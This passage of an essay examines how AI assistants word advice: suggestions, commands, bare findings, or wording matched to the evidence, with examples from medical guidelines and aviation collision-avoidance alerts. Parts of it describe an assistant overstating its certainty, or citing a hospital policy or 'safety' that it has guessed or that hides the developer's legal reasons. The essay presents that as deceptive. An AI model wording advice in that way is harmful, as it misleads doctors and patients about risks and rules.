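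| Policy | Both errors equally harmful | Following wrong advice four times as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Always suggest | +18 | −45 |
| Always command | +33 | −82.5 |
| Findings only | +6 | −15 |
| Match | +42 | +7.5 |

Matching does best in both columns, but only if the assistant rates the strength of its evidence accurately. If it gets 20% of the cases of each kind wrong, matching does no better than always commanding in the first column and no better than reporting findings in the second. The 25-point gap between commands and suggestions is also a high estimate, since commands persuaded people less than polite suggestions did in some of the chatbot experiments.

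**Always suggesting** suits an assistant whose accuracy nobody has measured, since it limits how far people follow the assistant's mistakes and provokes little reactance. The main weakness of this policy is that it hides differences in importance. A doctor who reads "you may consider" in every message can't tell a fatal drug interaction from a minor one. Several suggestions at once can also confuse people. One physician in the sepsis experiment complained about "opposing recommendations with similar confidence".

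An assistant could **phrase every recommendation as a command**. Commands are easy to understand, and they work best when the system is much more accurate than its users and delay is harmful. But if every recommendation is a command, users can no longer tell from the wording when there is danger. Commands may also discourage people from waiting or looking for more information when nobody knows the answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with AI advice were less willing to suspend judgement, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. The study concerns AI advice in general, so it is only indirect evidence about commands.

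**Giving only the findings** is the best policy when users are better than the system at choosing an action, or when the system may be biased, as in the crisis hotline experiment. But it gives little help to people who don't know what a finding implies, such as a patient reading a kidney result. Experts may also want more. In the sepsis experiment, 23 physicians who saw options to avoid said they would rather see what to do.

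Medicine already has rules for matching the strength of a recommendation to the evidence. Under the rules in *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025), guideline authors generally make a strong recommendation only when they have high or moderate certainty in the evidence. When certainty is low, they make a conditional recommendation in all but special circumstances. Even with good evidence, they make a strong recommendation only if the benefits clearly outweigh the drawbacks.

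Guideline writers often break this rule. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* (Chong, Sharp and colleagues, 2023) examined eight national guidelines in Ireland and found that 96 of 151 strong recommendations (64%) were based on low or very low certainty evidence, or on no studies at all. GRADE recognises five situations that can justify strong advice on weak evidence, including a threat to life and possible catastrophic harm. Chong and colleagues could match roughly seven in ten of the strong recommendations with low or very low certainty evidence to one of the five. However, none of the guidelines gave this as the reason, so readers could not tell a justified exception from overconfidence.

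Chong and colleagues also cite research suggesting that some authors avoid conditional recommendations because they fear doctors will ignore them. Companies that measure an assistant's success by adherence would have the same incentive to use stronger words than the evidence supports. If many did so, readers would learn to discount strong wording, and matching the wording to the evidence would lose its advantage.

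### Emergencies

Commands make the most sense when delay could be fatal and obeying a mistaken one does little harm. A good example is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which gives pilots commands to climb, descend or level off when two aircraft may collide.

*Assessment of pilot response to TCAS RA guidance material*, from the airlines' trade association IATA, says that pilots must respond immediately to a command from the collision-avoidance system (TCAS), even if air traffic control has told them to do something else, unless obeying would endanger the aircraft. Many of these commands turn out to have been unnecessary, but an article in the aviation safety magazine *HindSight* (2010) points out that a pilot cannot judge this accurately at the time and has no time to ask. If ignoring a necessary command were 1,000 times as harmful as obeying an unnecessary one, pilots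 should obey even if only one command in 500 were necessary.

The wording still matters. Earlier versions of the system used the command "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which meant that the pilot had to climb or descend more slowly. In a bulletin for EUROCONTROL, the European air navigation organisation, Drozdowski reports that monitoring found up to 23 incorrect responses to it a year. "Adjust" does not specify the direction of the change. The next version replaced the command with "Level off, level off", according to EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012). Both are imperatives, but the new one describes what the aircraft should end up doing.

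Even a clear command does not guarantee the right response. *What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020) used radar data from nine million flight hours to check how pilots responded. Eight seconds after the first command, 38% of responses were correct and 34% were in the opposite direction. For "Level off" commands, the figures were both about 40%. Among commands that lasted at least 12 seconds, 55% of responses were correct by the 12-second mark. Radar data are somewhat delayed and imprecise, but an expanded analysis, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), also concluded that pilots often respond incorrectly. Neither analysis measures how much the change of wording helped, because the data come from after the change.

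Pilots report higher adherence than the radar studies found. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed* describes a survey of 3,800 pilots, who reported not following 15% of commands and responding in the opposite direction to 6%. The survey and the radar studies used different methods, but the gap is another reason to be cautious about self-reported adherence.

An assistant could follow the same approach when someone describes crushing chest pain. "Call an ambulance now" should come before any explanation, because an unnecessary call does much less harm than an untreated heart attack. Pilots have an advantage over chatbot users, though, because they learn and practise the rule in advance. The kidney alert is seldom an emergency, so the doctor usually has time to read a reason.

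### Choices that depend on values

When someone asks whether to accept a promotion or spend more time with their children, the right answer depends on what they care about. No single answer is right for everyone, and an assistant can't settle the question with more evidence.

Medical guidelines weaken a recommendation when patients' values vary or are uncertain. Under the *UK clinical guideline for the prevention and treatment of osteoporosis*, either condition makes a conditional recommendation more likely, even if the evidence is good.

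People may want an adviser to reason from their values more than they want it to agree with them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 people read replies from three AI advisers to eight everyday dilemmas and chose which they would rather ask. They most often chose the adviser that argued from the value they ranked higher but recommended against the decision that value favoured (40% of choices), ahead of the adviser that matched both their values and the decision those values favoured (about 32%). Some may have wanted to hear another side. The experiment measured preferences, so it doesn't show which adviser led to better decisions.

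An assistant could word its advice as a condition: "If time with your children matters most to you now, turn down the promotion. If you are more worried about money, take it." This recommends an action for each priority without choosing the person's priorities for them. It would be a poor reply to someone who has already explained their priorities and wants a verdict.

### Experts with information the system lacks

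An expert who rejects advice may have information the system lacks. In the pilots' survey, the most common reason for not following a command (45% of cases) was that the pilot could see the other aircraft. In the urgent care study, doctors were better than the AI at adapting to information that came up during the visit.

Such information isn't always decisive. A pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft. Professors of otology in the ear study rejected the AI's diagnosis more often than junior doctors did, but their final diagnosis was right in only 11 of the 26 cases where they rejected it.

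Stating the assumptions behind a recommendation can help experts use what they know. For example, an AI could write, "Halve the dose. This assumes that today's kidney result is correct and that the patient is not on dialysis." A doctor who knows that the laboratory mixed up two samples then has a good reason to reject the advice, while doctors without such information have less excuse to ignore it.

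Withholding some advice may also make people more likely to accept the rest. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave people a series of personal finance decisions with help from an AI. One version advised on every decision, while the other sometimes withheld advice and told users that it advised selectively. Selective advice increased acceptance among people who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance, and tended to reduce it among those who did not. The self-rated experts also found the decisions less mentally demanding when the advice was selective. The researchers chose at random when to withhold advice, so better advice can't explain the effect. However, the self-rated experts were not necessarily real experts. All the advice was also sound, so the experiment didn't test whether people would accept more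 bad advice too.

### Does forceful wording bypass judgement?

Even if a wording improves decisions, choosing it for its effect on adherence may be wrong. The argument has five steps:

1. An adviser should influence a competent adult's decision by giving reasons that the person can weigh.
2. Changing "You may consider halving the dose" to "You must halve the dose" adds no reason if the facts stay the same.
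3. If more doctors then halve the dose, something other than a reason has moved them, such as fear of blame or a habit of obedience.
4. Influence of this kind bypasses their judgement.
5. An adviser who chooses the wording for this influence is therefore manipulating them, even if the advice is right.

Zeiser gives the first premise some support by arguing that decision software should leave people "answerable", meaning able to explain and justify their decisions. A doctor who halved the dose because the drug was building up can do that, but one who halved it because the alert used the word "must" can only point to the alert. Collision commands can be consistent with the premise, because pilots can examine the reasons for the rule during training and use their judgement in advance.

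The second premise is the weakest. Sher and McKenzie argue in their work on framing that a speaker's choice of words can be evidence. If software uses "must" only for serious dangers, the word gives the doctor a reason to act. The argument then applies only to software that uses "must" without good grounds. Using the word that way is a form of deception, because it leads the doctor to infer a danger that may not exist.

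A broader reply is that an adviser can't be at fault merely because its wording influences people, since no phrasing is neutral. Readers will take a plain sentence as confident and a flag as a sign that something is wrong. Zeiser adds that people can't avoid relying on other people's value judgements when they gather evidence, such as when they accept a scientific study's findings.

Some wordings are still more acceptable than others. Designers can choose the words that give readers the most accurate idea of the evidence and the stakes, or the words that get the most clicks on "accept". When these differ, the wording chosen for clicks works by giving readers a less accurate idea. One way to check a choice is to ask whether the designers could explain it to readers without weakening its effect. They could explain that an alert uses "must" because the danger is serious and well established,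 but telling doctors that it uses "must" because more of them obey that word would weaken its effect.

Gentle wording can also mislead. A vague warning such as "The drug may cause harm" leaves the doctor to guess how serious and how likely the harm is. When an assistant rates a serious danger as almost certain, softening its advice to "you may consider" to avoid annoying the doctor withholds a reason to act.

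### When "policy requires" is honest

An appeal to a rule or a danger is honest if the rule or danger exists and applies to the case, and the reader can check this.

An alert should say "Hospital policy requires half the dose" only if a current policy requires it for this drug at this level of kidney function, and the alert links to the relevant passage. The wording is unjustified if the policy only asks doctors to consider a lower dose, or if a language model has guessed that the hospital probably has such a policy. Users can't easily detect a wrong guess, so an assistant should mention a policy only when it has the text.

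An assistant can give "for safety" as a reason if it names the danger and gives the reader a way to find out how likely it is. If the real reason is the developer's legal risk, the phrase is misleading, and an honest assistant would instead write "The company that runs this service does not allow it to recommend doses." This still appeals to a rule, but it doesn't suggest that the dose itself is dangerous.

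In an emergency there may be no time to check. The test can still apply before or afterwards, as it does for pilots, who can read the rules on collision-avoidance commands while they are on the ground.

If the alert gives the medical reason as well as the policy, a doctor can recognise when that reason doesn't apply to a patient and ask for an exception.

### One recommendation at three levels of evidence

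The table applies the matching policy to the patient who takes 1,000 mg a day and whose kidneys filter 38 ml a minute. The findings about the drug are invented.

| Evidence | Wording |
|---|---|
| High certainty, and the benefit clearly outweighs the drawbacks | "Halve the dose to 500 mg a day. Kidney function is 38 ml/min. At this level, 1,000 mg causes seizures in about 1 patient in 20, and 500 mg in about 1 in 200. Both doses control the disease equally well." |
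| Moderate certainty, and the benefits and drawbacks are close | "Consider halving the dose to 500 mg a day. The drug builds up at 38 ml/min and probably causes more seizures, but the lower dose controls the disease less well. Keeping the present dose is reasonable if the patient has relapsed on a lower one." |
| Low certainty | "Kidney function is 38 ml/min. The kidneys clear this drug, so it may build up, but no good study shows whether this harms patients. The options include halving the dose and measuring the drug's level in the blood." |

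The verb weakens from one row to the next, but each version also describes the evidence, so readers don't have to know what "consider" means in a guideline. Each version expresses doubt about a particular claim. None of them hedges the kidney result, because it is equally certain in all three.

High stakes can justify a command even when the evidence is weak. If the possible harm were fatal and temporarily lowering the dose carried little risk, the assistant could write: "Halve the dose today and ask a kidney specialist about the long-term dose. Only two case reports link this drug to fatal seizures at 38 ml/min, but a few days on the lower dose are unlikely to do harm." This command is as strong as the one in the first row of the table, but the doctor can see that the evidence is weak and that the command rests on the size of the danger.

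### Tested and inferred advice

Researchers have tested parts of this approach, mostly in written cases or online tasks. Other parts are based on the derivation, on practice in medicine and aviation, or on the ethical argument.

| Advice | Basis |
|---|---|
| Name one action instead of several to avoid | Tested with 228 physicians on written sepsis cases |
| Withhold some advice from confident users | Tested on personal finance decisions, where all the advice was sound |
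| Hedge the doubtful answers and leave the rest plain | Partly tested; the benefit depends on how well the system knows its own errors |
| Name the exact action in a command | Inferred from pilots' errors |
| Use commands in emergencies | Inferred from the costs of delay and from aviation rules |
| State the recommendation's assumptions | Inferred from experts' reasons for rejecting advice |
| Match the wording to the evidence and stakes | Inferred; guideline authors use a similar system |
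| Cite only rules and dangers that readers can check | Ethical argument; its effect on decisions is unknown |

None of the experiments described here compared all four policies. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people update their beliefs after AI recommendations, leaves the effect of wording to future work. It proposes comparing "more likely" with an explicit recommendation, a calibrated probability or a confidence interval, and varying the confidence level the AI must reach before it recommends anything.

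Researchers could test matching by randomly assigning each doctor to an assistant that follows one of the four policies. All the assistants would give the same advice, some of it wrong. Recording each doctor's first answer and final decision would give d, a and Δ directly. The trial should run for weeks, because matching depends on doctors learning that a command from their assistant means strong evidence or serious danger.
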